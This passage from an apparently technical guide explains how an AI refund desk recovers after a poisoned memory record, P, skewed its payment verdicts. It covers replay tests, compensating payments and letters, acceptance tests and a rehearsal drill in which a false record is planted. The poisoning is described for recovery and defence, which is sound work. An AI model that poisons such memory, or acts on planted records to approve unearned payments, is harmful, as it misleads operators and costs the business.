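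A quick first pass is to run each case five times without the removed records. If the desk originally paid and all five runs refuse, the original verdict probably doesn't hold, because a model that approved half the time would refuse five times in a row about 3% of the time. For 84 decisions this takes 420 calls, or 21 minutes at three seconds each. Cases with mixed results need more runs, perhaps 20 with the removed records and 20 without, all on the same model. Comparing new runs with the logged verdict would confuse P's effect with the effect of any change the provider had made to the model since.

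Even if P had affected none of the 84 comparisons, about four would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The results therefore help decide which cases an employee reviews first. Where the model still approves about half the time without P, a replay can't show what the decision would have been, and the employee has to decide the claim on its merits.

### Payments and letters

The desk has to disconnect the payment and email tools before it re-scores anything, because a replay can easily send a second payment. A replay also can't undo payments already made or letters already sent.

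Retro handles effects outside the computer with compensating actions. For example, if a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro emails the user the difference. Where no such action exists, it stops and prompts the administrator. Warp queues conflicts until the affected user next logs in. It can't undo the disclosure of private data, but it can help identify the people affected. Eisenach and colleagues state the same limit for L3M, which can restore an agent's files but can't undo a web request that has already left the machine.

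The refund desk's compensating actions depend on who gained from the error. If the desk wrongly refused a customer, it should pay the refund and send a correction. The customers behind D1, D2 and D3 received money they weren't due, but they may have described their showers honestly. Whether the desk can or should ask for the money back is a legal and commercial question, and for small sums it may prefer to bear the loss. The desk should log each correction as a new event that refers to the original decision, which preserves the record of what it told the customer at the time.

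If another service has used the wrong verdicts, it needs the corrections too. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich) describes a system that passes repairs between web services, even when some are temporarily unavailable. A desk without such software can at least keep a list of the services it has notified and the ones that have confirmed the correction.

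### Acceptance tests

The first test is whether any removed record comes back. The desk can compare every identifier in the new index with the tombstones, which is more reliable than searching for P. It should also repeat the searches that used to return P on every replica. Lin and colleagues add that a test must show that the deleted content was accessible before the deletion. If a search never found P, not finding it now is no evidence that it was removed. Summaries have no identifier to look for, so the desk has to probe them with questions. If 300 varied questions reveal no trace of P, the true rate at which such questions would reveal it could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

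Searches that never returned a removed record should give the same results after the rebuild. To check this, the desk can take a sample of these searches from the log and compare the results from the old index, the new index and an exact search over the same records. The exact search is the standard because the old index may also have missed records. If the exact search returns H1, H2 and H3 and the new index finds only two of them, its recall for that request is two thirds. To find unreachable records, Xiao and colleagues request as many results as the index has records and note which ones are missing. A graph in which H3 is unreachable would fail this check even if its average recall were excellent.

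The test requests should then return to their clean scores, which is 40 for the hot-water request. The expected score depends on what the store contains, so it is 49.0 if employees have confirmed the three re-scored claims and released them with their new scores. If the model's scores vary between runs, the desk also needs to know how often a test fails by chance. *Forgetting Without Restarting* measures this by running the same tests on agents that never saw the deleted information. The desk can run its tests on a copy of the store from before P arrived, and accept the repair if the new index fails no more often than that copy.

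An empty store would pass the first test, so Lin and colleagues also require proof that the memory is still useful. Before testing, the operator sets a minimum score on legitimate work, which must be higher than the system's score with its memory switched off. For the refund desk, the score could be how often the system agrees with employees on a set of confirmed claims.

Finally, the desk should rehearse the whole procedure before it needs it. One employee plants a harmless false record in a test copy, such as an approved refund for an invented kind of listing, and submits enough similar claims to produce several descendants and a line in the nightly guidance. The employee also inserts a second record directly into the index, without a log event. The rest of the team starts with only one wrong decision. Because the employee knows what was planted, the desk can measure how long the search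 took, how many descendants the team found and how many legitimate records it removed by mistake. Last, the desk restores the previous night's backup of the test copy and checks that neither planted record comes back.
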